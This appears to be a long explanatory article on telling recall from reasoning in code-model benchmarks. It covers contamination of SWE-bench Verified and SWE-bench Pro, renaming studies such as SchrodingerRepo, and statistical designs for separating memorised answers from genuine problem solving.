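- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy library. The fix deleted those lines, so they were in the project before it, and the model could have learned them from any older copy of Astropy.
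- GPT-5.2 recalled a new condition in Django's login code, `if username is None or password is None`. OpenAI describes its answer as the exact reference patch, but the model put the check at the top of the function. The developers put it a few lines further down, after the code that looks for the username under another field name. In the model's position, the check would turn away users on any site that passes the username as, say, `email`.

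OpenAI's other reason is that many tests reject correct solutions. Engineers audited 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required particular implementation details. In 18.8%, they checked for behaviour that the description didn't mention.

These percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark, because the audit covered only tasks that gave o3 trouble. It found about 82 flawed tasks, which is 16% of the 500. If all the others were sound, a model with no prior knowledge could solve about 84% of the benchmark, and the best score at the time was already 80.9%.

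One of the flawed tasks concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python classes. The issue asks for pyreverse to take type hints into account. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a correct solution fails if it uses another name, and the tests favor a model that remembers the original. The TLA+ tasks had the same problem.

A model can know such a name without remembering the patch. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue didn't clearly ask for. In its reasoning, the model wrote that Django may have added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2. Django's public release notes contain this kind of fact.

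### What happened to the replacement?

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where its tests had found fewer and milder signs of contamination and no model had reproduced a complete patch. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. AI agents and a researcher had found 200 broken tasks among the 731 public ones, and a separate team of engineers had found 249. The best score on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

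*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, one person's audit of the full set of tasks, estimates that 15% to 24% are unsolvable. It also found tests that required exact class names, which a model could only guess or remember.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. In 141 of them, the main fault was that the tests required behaviour, names or files not mentioned in the instructions. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks that remained.

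The repairs also give a little evidence about memory. In one task, a security scanner had to list an application as `Sample`, although the instructions pointed to `Sample.app`. No agent solved the task until the instructions stated this rule. All five agents that then tried it succeeded. A model that remembered the patch could have known the rule without being told. Of the 27 instruction repairs that Dan and colleagues examined in this way, 18 were for tasks that every agent had failed before. But the reviewers found many of the faults by looking at failures, so these tasks don't show how often memory helped elsewhere. The revised benchmark stops agents from looking up fixes online, but the fixes are older than the models, so the models could still have memorised them.

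### Translating a repository while the agent works

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tested what happens when a famous project is made to look unfamiliar. They first checked how much the models remembered about SWE-bench Verified. A model saw a task's ID and a small part of the issue. Human experts then gradually revealed more of the issue and looked for correct details that the model had not yet been shown. For every model, they found clear signs of memory in more than 65% of the tasks, and recall of the patch or tests in more than 18%. Some of the other correct details could be good guesses, since an issue often hints at which file is faulty.

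Their system, SchrodingerRepo, changes names and paths without editing the project:

1. Before the test, a program collects the names that belong to the project, leaving out Python's own names and those of external libraries.
2. It splits the names into words and gives each word a replacement. `QuerySet` becomes `LedgerSuite`, and `Query` can become `Ledger` in other names too.
3. While the agent works, a translator puts the new names into everything the agent sees, including the issue, the files and the error messages. It translates the agent's commands back before they run.
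4. The final patch is in the original names, so the benchmark's usual tests can mark it.

The code that runs keeps its original names, so the renaming can't break it.

Renaming is one of four levels of change. At another level, a language model rewords the issue. Of the remaining two, one reorders the functions and classes in a file, and the other rewrites the code near the fix without changing what it does. Chen and colleagues ran the project's tests on these altered versions to confirm that the bug was still there and everything else still worked. To reduce computing costs, they altered only the code that the reference patch touches.

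These are the percentages of issues that three of the models solved:

| What changed | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.6 | 46.8 | 72.8 |
| Wording of the issue | 44.6 | 46.8 | 70.8 |
| Names and paths | 37.2 | 40.4 | 66.8 |
| Order within files | 43.0 | 43.4 | 72.0 |
| Code near the fix | 43.4 | 44.6 | 70.0 |
| All four | 36.2 | 35.6 | 66.8 |

The full set of changes lowered these scores by 6.0 to 11.2 points. A fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, lost 14.4 points, but it attempted only the 300 issues with the strongest signs of memory, so its drop isn't comparable with the others.

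Changing names and paths lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, more than any other single change. This accounts for DeepSeek's entire drop and a little over half of GPT-5.4-mini's. Rewording the issue had almost no effect, so the models' success didn't depend much on the exact text of a familiar issue.

### Where did the extra effort go?

With all four changes, the agents took 62% to 116% more actions per issue. For the two models Chen and colleagues analysed in detail, more than 80% of the extra actions were exploration, and the rest were editing and testing. GPT-5.4-mini mostly searched and read files. DeepSeek also ran many small pieces of code to see what they did. Its longer search may be why it lost a smaller share of its score.

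In one Django issue, methods that Django creates automatically, with names like `get_FOO_display()`, replaced methods that users had written themselves. With the original names, the agent searched for that naming pattern, found the right file at once and finished in 37 actions. After the changes, it needed 217 actions to reach the same patch.

That case also hints at a problem with the translation. The agent searched for methods to do with "display", but the translation had renamed them to `render_%s_label`. The issue had apparently kept the old word, perhaps because `get_FOO_display` is a pattern and not a real name in the code. If so, this mismatch caused some of the extra work, and an agent with no memory of Django would have had the same trouble.

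### Did the agents lose memory or information?

The new names also remove true information, since any programmer can infer from `Query` that the code is about finding data, whereas `Ledger` suggests accounting. Some of the drop may also come from tests that require unstated names. An agent might remember `get_annotation`, or guess it from a neighbouring function such as `get_visibility`, but translated names make both harder. The limit of 250 actions could also have contributed, at least for DeepSeek, which averaged about 100 actions per issue after the changes.

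To check whether the changes made the tasks harder in themselves, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini 110 issues reported after the model's release. It solved 19 of them (17.27%) with the changes and the same number without. The researchers conclude that the changes remove familiar cues without making the tasks more difficult.

This sample is too small to rule out a loss like the one on SWE-bench Verified, where GPT-5.4-mini lost 24% of its original score. The same proportional loss here would be four or five issues, or about 4 percentage points. If four issues went from solved to unsolved and four went the other way, the estimated drop would be zero, with a margin of error of about 5 points in either direction, so a 4-point loss would still be plausible. Detecting a drop that small would take several hundred new issues.

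The new issues were also harder. The model solved fewer than one in five, and the ones it solved may have been those where the faulty code was easy to find whatever the names were. The difference-in-differences comparison in the TLA+ experiment didn't have this problem.

The number of actions is better evidence. The changes made GPT-5.4-mini take 76% more actions on SWE-bench Verified, but only 8% more on the new issues. If strange names made any project harder to search, the increases should have been closer. Even before the changes, the model took more actions on the new issues, averaging 15.8 against 11.3 on SWE-bench Verified, as one would expect if it had to explore projects it didn't know. But the projects may also differ in size and structure, which would affect how much searching they need.

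Even a perfect result on new issues wouldn't show which kind of memory mattered, because a new issue has no patch to remember but can come from an old project whose layout and vocabulary the model knows well. If losing that knowledge were enough to make agents fail, scores should also have fallen on new issues in well-known projects. But Chen and colleagues found that the extra effort was greater in popular, long-established projects, which suggests that familiarity with a project saves work even when there is no patch to recall.

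### What do models know before they open a project?

Researchers can test directly whether a model has memorized a project's layout by asking it which file is faulty without showing it the project. According to *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), Liang and colleagues found in 2025 that models named the right path up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench Verified and up to 53% for projects outside the benchmark.

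The 23-point gap may come from memory, but clearer issue descriptions could also contribute. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) points out that engineers chose the Verified issues for being clearly described, which makes the faulty file easier to guess. The mix of projects and the complexity of the patches could matter too. On other projects, a model could still find the right path 53% of the time without having seen the benchmark, although it may have known some of those projects.

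Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Code-QA-Bench*, asked broader questions about ten of the SWE-bench projects, such as how the testing tool pytest combines several errors that occur during clean-up. The models answered without the project, then with its code but no comments or documentation, and finally with everything. A language model marked the answers for accuracy, completeness and specificity. These are the scores out of 100 on 528 questions that the code alone can answer:

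| Model | No access | Code only | Code and documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0 | 89.1 | 91.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 44.2 | 89.2 | 89.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 51.4 | 87.3 | 88.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.2 | 77.2 | 75.5 |

Access to the code raised the average score from 50 to 86. Zhang and colleagues highlight a gain of 23 points, which comes from a smaller set of 100 questions about documentation and so understates how much the models learned by reading the code.

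An average of 50 without access doesn't mean the models remembered half of the answers. A third of the marks are for naming specific files and functions, and the questions contain some names. A programmer who had never used pytest could also guess part of the answer about combining errors. Questions about projects that no model had seen would show how many marks such guesses earn.

DeepSeek had the lowest score without access to the code but matched Claude once it could read it, so good answers did not require prior knowledge of these projects. But the code kept all its identifiers, so the experiment can't show whether the models would have understood it as well with different names.

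### Changing the inputs in a familiar project

*RepoReasoner* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took 858 checks from the tests of 14 Python projects, hid the expected value in each, and asked models to predict it. Unlike in CRUXEval, the models had to follow the program through several files. A second version of each check kept the names but changed the input and the expected value, so a memorised answer would be wrong.

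The models received either exactly the files that the program uses or files that a keyword search had picked out. These are some of the scores on the original checks, in per cent, and the drops with new inputs, in points:

| Model | Right files: original score | Drop | Searched files: original score | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.1 | 4.1 | 58.5 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 66.6 | 7.8 | 54.1 | 2.5 |
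| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.4 | 4.0 | 53.9 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 50.8 | 8.8 | 36.0 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 14B | 46.8 | 3.0 | 34.1 | −0.5 |

When given the right files, all seven models did worse on the new inputs, by 5.4 points on average. Wang and colleagues take this as confirmation that the models rely partly on memorisation.

Lost recall is a hard way to explain the drop, because the drop shrank to an average of 1.2 points with searched files. A model that remembers an expected value can give it even when important code is missing, so a drop caused by lost recall should have been at least as large with those files.

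Harder inputs explain the pattern better than memory does. Wang and colleagues told their rewriting tool to design "a more complex test case" with unusual values and different types of data. In one example, the new input contained invalid settings, so the program took a different path. Extra difficulty matters most when a model has the code it needs to work out the answer, because with important files missing, it may fail on both versions. Memory could still explain the results if the right files triggered it, but showing that would require a test with new inputs of equal difficulty.

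### Rebuilding a project from memory

*E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest sign that recent models store whole programs. An agent receives a written specification and an empty folder, and has to build a complete project without internet access. The 186 tasks are based on real public projects, but the agent is not given their code.

To look for memorised code, Ding and colleagues split each program into overlapping runs of 12 tokens. If $G$ is the collection of runs in the agent's code and $R$ the collection in the original, then

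$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|G \cap R|}{|G|}$$

An overlap of 50% means that half of the runs in the agent's code also occur in the original. The last column compares the share of tasks solved above 50% overlap with the share solved below it:

| Model | Highest overlap | Tasks above 50% | Tasks above 75% | Difference in solve rate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 98.4% | 30 | 13 | −0.6 |
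| Claude Opus 5 | 97.8% | 25 | 10 | +9.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.5% | 24 | 8 | +5.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 94.5% | 4 | 2 | Not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.9% | 2 | 1 | Not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 0 | 0 | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14.4% | 0 | 0 | Not reported |

Chance can't plausibly explain overlaps above 90%, since eight of the 13 models never exceeded about a third on any task. The projects weren't especially famous either, as half had fewer than about 800 stars (a kind of bookmark) on GitHub. Claude Opus 4.8 reproduced far more code than Opus 4.6, so visible memorisation can vary a lot between versions of a model.

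Ding and colleagues note that models often failed even when the overlap was large. But the comparison can't show whether memory helped. Each model had only 24 to 30 tasks above 50% overlap, so even a difference of 9.6 points could easily be due to chance. The tasks with more overlap may also have been harder, which would hide any benefit from memory.

Names in the specification may have helped trigger this recall, but the experiment didn't vary them. It does show that a model can reproduce a program without seeing any of the original code, which is another reason renaming may not block all recall.

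### Which memories help in everyday work?

A remembered patch is of little use to most developers, because their bug doesn't have a public fix yet. One exception is a team that still runs an old version of Django and needs a repair that newer versions already contain. Layout and vocabulary are useful more often:

| What the agent remembers | New issue in Django itself | Company website built with Django | Company software that uses no well-known framework |
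|---|---|---|---|
| Patches for past Django issues | Rarely useful | Useful if an old version has a known bug | Not useful |
| Django's layout | Saves searching | Useful when an error leads into Django's code | Not useful |
| Django's vocabulary | Useful throughout | Useful wherever the website's code calls Django | Mostly not useful |

For someone who maintains Django, an agent that goes straight to the right file is better at the job, and a score on translated code would understate how useful it is. But the names and folders in a company's private software are new to every model, so a score on the original SWE-bench projects may overstate how quickly an agent will find the faulty code there.

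Scores drop by 6.0 to 7.4 points under SchrodingerRepo's renaming, but this doesn't show how much of the original score would carry over to either kind of work. The renaming changes folders, file names and identifiers together, so the drop combines the effects of losing the layout and losing the vocabulary. The renaming may also keep models from recalling patches. Renaming only the paths in one run and only the identifiers in another would show how much each contributes.

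## How can an evaluation tell reasoning from recall?

If a model scores lower after a single change to a program, the drop usually has several possible explanations. Evaluators can rule some of them out by changing one thing at a time and working out in advance which wrong answer to expect under each explanation. Two kinds of test complement each other. The first changes the names in a program without affecting its behaviour, so a model that follows the code should give the same answer as before. The second changes what the program does under the original names, so the model's answer should change.

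### Choosing the new names

Different kinds of new names remove different things, so a good test uses several. These are five versions of the name `total`:

| Version | Name | Compare with | What a drop suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | `total` | | |
| Synonym | `added` | Original | The exact wording helped, as it would in recall |
| Unrelated word | `river` | Synonym | The meaning helped |
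| Misleading word | `count` | Unrelated word | The model adopted the false meaning |
| Random string | `xqvzk` | Unrelated word | Strange names are hard to work with |

All five names have five letters, but names of equal length can still differ in token count. The random names in *ALIAS* were as long as the originals but took up more tokens. Evaluators can check each candidate with the tested model's tokenizer and keep only names that split into the same number of tokens.

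Another option is to shuffle a program's own names among its variables, which introduces no strange strings. Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Code Models Understand Programming Concepts?*, tested both shuffled names and random strings on ten models completing partly written programs. On the easier problems, shuffling changed whether the finished program passed its tests in 21% of cases on average, and random strings did so in 17%. Shuffling had the larger effect for nine of the ten models. Unfamiliar names alone therefore can't explain the harm, because familiar names in the wrong places were more harmful. The models are all from 2023 or earlier, so the effect sizes are out of date.

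### Checking the programs and the marking

Evaluators can confirm that a renamed program still behaves the same way by running both versions on the same inputs, which have to include edge cases. If a faulty renaming tool changed `>` to `>=` in `total`, both versions would return 32 for `[5, 12, 20]`, but for `[10, 12]` the original would return 12 and the renamed copy would return 22.

An evaluation also has to mark answers by their behaviour, as in the second round of marking in *ALIAS*, so that a correct answer can't fail only because of a name.

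Testing a model on new inputs makes it harder for the model to answer from memorized outputs. Evaluators can get the correct answers by running the program, which is more reliable than asking a model for them. *From Laboratory to Real-World Applications* (2026) describes a way to do this for existing software tests. A language model rewrites the test and turns its checks into print statements, the computer runs the rewritten test, and the model rebuilds the checks from the printed values. The new test counts only if it runs without errors, its checks pass, and it calls the same functions in the same order as the original.

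New inputs should also be about as hard as the old ones. For `total`, `[7, 13, 21]` is a good replacement for `[5, 12, 20]`, because the loop again skips the first price and adds the other two, giving 34. If the new list had ten prices, a drop in accuracy could come from either lost recall or the extra work.

*RE-IMAGINE* (2025) found that accuracy on CRUXEval fell even after changes designed to add very little complexity, and took this as a strong sign that the benchmark had leaked into the models' training data. A small increase in difficulty could still explain some of the fall. Making the same changes to functions that no model could have seen would show how much.

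The design therefore also needs new programs. If the drop from renaming is just as large on programs written after a model's training, memory of particular programs can't explain the drop on those new ones. With open models, researchers can also train copies on different halves of a test set, as *ALIAS* did, so that each copy has seen one half but not the other.

### Keeping the names and changing the behaviour

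The complementary test needs only a small edit to the running example:

```python
def total(prices):
    result = 0
    for price in prices:
        if price > 12:
            result = result + price
    return result
```

Raising the threshold from 10 to 12 changes the answer for `[5, 12, 20]` from 32 to 20. A model that repeats a stored answer will still output 32, and one that adds every number because of the word "total" will output 37. Since the names are unchanged, unfamiliar names can't explain a mistake.

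A threshold of 11 would not separate reasoning from recall with this input, because the answer would still be 32. With a threshold of 12, a model that misreads `>` as `>=` would also get 32, so its mistake would look like recall. With 13, both readings give 20, so an answer of 32 is better evidence of memory.

In a related test, Hooda and colleagues took a program with an `if` and an `else`, reversed the condition and swapped the two branches, so the program still did the same thing. They then cut it off just after the condition and asked the model to continue. The right continuation was now the code that used to follow `else`.

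One program checked whether the left of two numbers was larger and, if so, added it to a running sum. With the condition reversed, the model should have added the right number. StarCoder, an open code model from 2023, wrote the same line as before, which added the smaller number.

Across the ten models, reversing conditions changed whether the program passed in 16% to 33% of cases. Swapping two independent statements, which shouldn't affect the result, did so in only 5% to 13%, so reversing conditions had an effect beyond that of editing the code in general. These figures include changes from fail to pass as well as from pass to fail, so they don't measure drops in score.

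Hooda and colleagues also counted the comparison symbols in StarCoder's training data and found that `>` was 3.8 times as common as `<=`. Replacing `>` with `<=` changed the success rate by 16.9%, while the opposite replacement changed it by 1.5%. The other two pairs of symbols showed the same pattern. These results suggest that StarCoder handles common patterns more easily. They don't show that it had stored these particular problems, although Hooda and colleagues discuss them under memorisation.

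### Tests that fit the old program

In a more recent experiment, *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026) changed the programs' behaviour directly. They asked eight models to write tests for short Java and Python programs and kept only the programs for which a model's first tests all passed. They then edited each program and asked the model, in a fresh session, to write tests for the new version.

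Some edits changed one line's behaviour, for example by replacing `+` with `-` or ending a loop one step early. Others, such as renaming variables or adding an empty `else`, did not change behaviour. The average pass rate fell from 100% to 66.5% after the first kind of edit and to 78.9% after the second.

Of the 23,977 tests that failed on programs with changed behaviour, 99% passed on the original program. In one case, GPT-5.2 wrote a test for a program that counts distinct strings. An edit had made the loop skip the last of ten strings, so the correct output was 9, but GPT-5.2 gave 10 as the expected output.

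Haroon and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on patterns from their training. The wrong tests did nearly always fit the old behaviour, as the 99% figure shows, but a model could make this mistake without having seen the original program. After a one-line edit, the rest of the code still points to the old behaviour. A loop that skips the last string looks like a bug, so a model may have written tests for what the programmer seemed to intend. This was still an error, because the prompt specified tests that pass on the given code, but it isn't necessarily recall.

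The drops in pass rate are harder to interpret. Because the researchers selected programs with perfect first results, some of the drop is probably due to luck, as in the repair study by De Koning and colleagues. The published average pass rate is 66.5%, but only 20% of the 119,163 generated tests failed, which implies a pass rate of 80%. The published average may give each program equal weight or count test sets that never ran as zero.

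Two additions would make this a much better test of memory. Repeating the request for the unedited programs would measure the drop caused by selection. Making the same edits to newly written programs would show how often models reconstruct the old behaviour without having seen it.

Behaviour-changing edits can also test what a model represents internally. When Vasson and colleagues removed a variable's role but kept its name, their probes ranked the original above the edited version in 81% to 88% of pairs. A classifier given only the name could do no better than chance.

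### Changing the rules of the language

Researchers can also keep a program unchanged and redefine its symbols. If the prompt states that `+` now subtracts, the original `total` returns −32 for `[5, 12, 20]`. A model is unlikely to have memorized that answer, because the same code never returns it for that input in ordinary Python.

Marinov and colleagues used this approach in their test of whether models can spot programs that break a rule. Of their 2,946 programs, a sixth were valid, and the rest were equally divided among five kinds of error, such as dividing by zero or using `break` outside a loop. These are some of the scores on the shorter, human-written programs, in per cent, with one of the two notations for the rules:

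| Model | Usual meanings | Swapped meanings | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 99 | 77 | 98 |
| Ministral 3 14B, step by step | 99 | 79 | 91 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, step by step | 99 | 81 | 72 |
| Ministral 3 14B, direct answer | 90 | 75 | 32 |
| Random guessing | 18 | 18 | 16 |

Across all models and both notations, the median drop was 19 points with swapped meanings and 32 with new symbols. This seems to contradict the earlier study by Thimmaiah and colleagues, in which swapped meanings lowered scores far more than new symbols did.

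The design of the task probably explains the difference. Of the five kinds of error, only division by zero depends directly on a symbol whose meaning was swapped. A model that ignored the new meanings could still recognise a misplaced `break` or an undeclared variable. It would fail mainly on the division errors, which make up a sixth of the programs, and so lose about 17 points. The median drop of 19 points is close to what ignoring the swap would produce. Marinov and colleagues did find that accuracy on division errors fell. The new symbols also replaced words such as `break`, so a model could hardly identify any error without using the rules.

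The results for DeepSeek-Qwen 32B show most clearly that old meanings can interfere. It lost only 1 point with new symbols, so it could apply unfamiliar rules, but it lost 22 points when familiar symbols changed meaning. For the weaker results in the table, trouble with the new symbols themselves was a larger problem than interference from old meanings.

The models in this test had at most 32 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to stronger ones such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which handled swapped meanings well on short programs in the earlier study. Altered rules also test the meaning of operators, and a model could keep using the usual meaning of `+` even if it relies little on variable names.

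An evaluation can also ask for the steps as well as the answer. When Thimmaiah and colleagues did this with the usual meanings, Gemini 2.5 Pro got at least 99% of the final values right, but gave a completely correct record of the rules and intermediate values for 25% to 32% of the short programs. That gap doesn't prove the model guessed the final values, because one wrong rule number made a whole record fail. For `total`, an easier version would ask only for the value of `result` after each price (0, 12 and 32).

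### Splitting items by date

When researchers don't know what a model trained on, they can compare items published before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. Alebachew, Vaishampayan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Code Snippets*, did this with real questions about Java projects from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. They tested two models from 2024 on 482 questions, without access to the projects. Two language models marked each answer from 1 to 10 against the answer that the person asking had accepted:

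| Model | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.59 | 5.44 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | 6.97 | 5.97 | 0.0024 |

The researchers attribute these drops to memorisation, and chance is an unlikely explanation. They also found answers that repeated accepted ones almost word for word, including their distinctive phrasing. Some of the older answers were therefore probably in the training data.

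The researchers didn't match old and new questions for difficulty, though, so the size of the drop doesn't measure the effect of memory. They note that programmers increasingly ask chatbots questions they would once have posted on Stack Overflow. If chatbots now answer the easy ones, the questions that still reach the site may be harder. New questions may also depend on facts about recent software versions that are missing from the model's training data and can't be worked out by reasoning.

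Another result supports this doubt. When Claude could search the project's code as well as draw on what it already knew, its score rose to 7.00 on the old questions and 5.68 on the new ones, widening the gap from 1.15 to 1.32. If missing knowledge of the project had caused the gap, access to the code should have helped more with the new questions and narrowed it. The search tools may have missed the relevant code, but the new questions being harder would also explain the result.

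Cutoff dates can also be wrong. Alebachew and colleagues used June 1, 2024 as GPT-4o's cutoff, which is later than the May 2024 release they tested. OpenAI's system card gives October 2023. They therefore counted about seven months of questions as seen that were probably new to the model, which would tend to make the real gap look smaller. Even when the cutoff is correct, an item dated after it may not be new, since people often repost old solutions and reuse old code.

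A cutoff split works better when several models with different cutoffs answer the same questions, as in the LeetCode comparison by Jain and colleagues. If the models rely on memory, each model's score should fall at its own cutoff, whereas harder questions should lower all the scores at the same time.

Combining the split between old and new programs with renaming is even better, because each program can then be compared with its own renamed version. The old and new programs should still be similar in length and complexity, and the model has to solve enough of the new ones that renaming could noticeably lower its score.

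### What each pattern of results supports

Together, the tests separate explanations that a single renaming drop would mix up:

| Explanation | Neutral names, old programs | Neutral names, new programs | Misleading names | Same names, changed behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of stored programs | Drop | Little or no drop | About the same drop as with neutral names | Wrong answers match the old output, mainly on old programs |
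| Association between a word and an operation | Drop if the names were accurate | Similar drop | Wrong answers fit the false name | Wrong answers fit the name, on old and new programs |
| Difficulty with unfamiliar names | Drop, larger with strange strings | Similar drop | Small drop if the words are ordinary and distinct | No extra errors |
| Semantic reasoning | No drop | No drop | No drop | Correct new answers |

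Wrong answers are often more informative than scores because they can match an old output or a misleading name, which suggests recall rather than reasoning. A single match could be a coincidence, so evaluators need to count matches across many programs and compare old programs with new ones.

Real models will rarely fit one row exactly. A model might recall popular contest problems, rely on names in long programs and trace short ones correctly. It might also recognise a problem from its structure, in which case renaming would have no effect and the results in the first three columns would look like semantic reasoning. Changing the behaviour the problem asks for can expose this, because the model would keep solving the familiar problem instead of the edited one.

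A high score on an old, popular benchmark isn't enough to identify recall either. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) measured how sensitive code models are to small changes on many benchmarks, and concluded that strong performance on a widely used one doesn't necessarily mean that its data leaked.

### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator tests a model on 200 old programs and 200 new ones, each with its original names and with neutral names. The results, which are invented, look like this:

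| Programs | Right before, wrong after | Wrong before, right after | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 old | 24 | 10 | 7 |
| 200 new | 16 | 12 | 2 |

Programs with the same result both times carry no information about the direction of the effect. McNemar's test therefore uses only the $b$ programs that the model lost and the $c$ that it gained:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

For the old programs, the test statistic is $14^2/34 \approx 5.8$, which gives a p-value of about 0.02. If names made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in fifty. For the new programs, it is $4^2/28 \approx 0.6$, with a p-value of about 0.45.

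It is tempting to conclude that the model relies on memory, because the drop is significant only for the old programs. But the evaluator hasn't yet tested whether the two drops differ. That requires the standard error of each drop, a measure of how much it would vary from one sample of $n$ programs to another:

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

The standard errors are about 2.9 points for the old programs and 2.6 for the new ones. Those for separate groups combine as

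$$\sqrt{2.9^2 + 2.6^2} \approx 3.9$$

The drops differ by 5 points, with a 95% interval of about −2.6 to 12.6. The results are compatible with both a large effect of memory and no effect.

The evaluator would need a standard error of about 1.8 points to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of programs, so this would take about 960 old and 960 new programs. With 470 of each, the chance would be about 50%. An 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference would take about 2,700 of each.

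Averaging several attempts per program can reduce the number of programs needed. Some programs change from right to wrong only because the model's answers vary, and averaging removes part of that noise. Running the original version twice shows how much noise there is. If averaging halved the variance, about 480 programs of each kind would be enough. Repeated attempts at the same program don't count as extra programs, and neither do several inputs to one function.

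The result for new programs doesn't show that names have no effect on them either. To support a claim of no effect, an evaluator can set a margin in advance, equal to the largest drop that wouldn't matter, and check whether the 90% interval stays within it in both directions. With a margin of 5 points, the new programs fail this test because their interval runs from about −2.3 to 6.3.

The margin has to be small relative to the score. GPT-5's result in *ALIAS* passed this test with the margin set at 5 points, but 5 points was almost half of its score.

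### What a benchmark report should publish

*ALIAS* recommends reporting drops separately for seen and unseen items, and listing every name that the marking requires or reporting tasks with hidden names separately. Many of the uncertainties in other renaming studies would also be easy to resolve if researchers published:

- the result for every program before and after each change, with the number of attempts, so that others can calculate paired statistics;
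- the wrong answers, and how many of them match the old output or fit a misleading name;
- the number of programs they excluded, and why;
- the exact model version, prompt and reasoning setting, with token counts and the number of answers that were cut off;
- the date of each program and the source for each model's training cutoff;
- the renaming tool and the results of its behaviour checks.

### The costs of changing programs

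Careful checks reduce the number of usable programs. *ALIAS* started with 146 system specifications and kept the 111 whose renamed versions passed every check. The excluded specifications may be the more complicated ones, so the filtered test set can be easier than the original benchmark.

Replacing names in the accompanying text is also error-prone. Programmers often use ordinary words as names, so a tool that replaces `price` everywhere in a task description will damage sentences about prices. *ALIAS* needed special rules to avoid this, which protected 45 descriptions from damage.

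Altered code can also look unnatural. Few programmers would write a loop that does nothing or call a shopping function `river`. Poor performance on such code may be weak evidence of how a model handles ordinary work, although random names do appear in software that developers have deliberately made hard to read. Replacing names with synonyms keeps the code natural but removes less information than replacing them with random words.

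Once a renamed test set is public, models can train on its programs and answers, just as they can with the original, and the new names become cues for recall. Chen and colleagues avoid publishing a fixed renamed copy by translating names while the agent works. An evaluator could go further by drawing new names for each test and averaging over several sets, so that one choice of names doesn't decide the result. A program's structure is still recognisable under new names, so evaluators also need new programs. At the sample sizes in the worked example, they would have to write and check about a thousand, and replace them once they become public.
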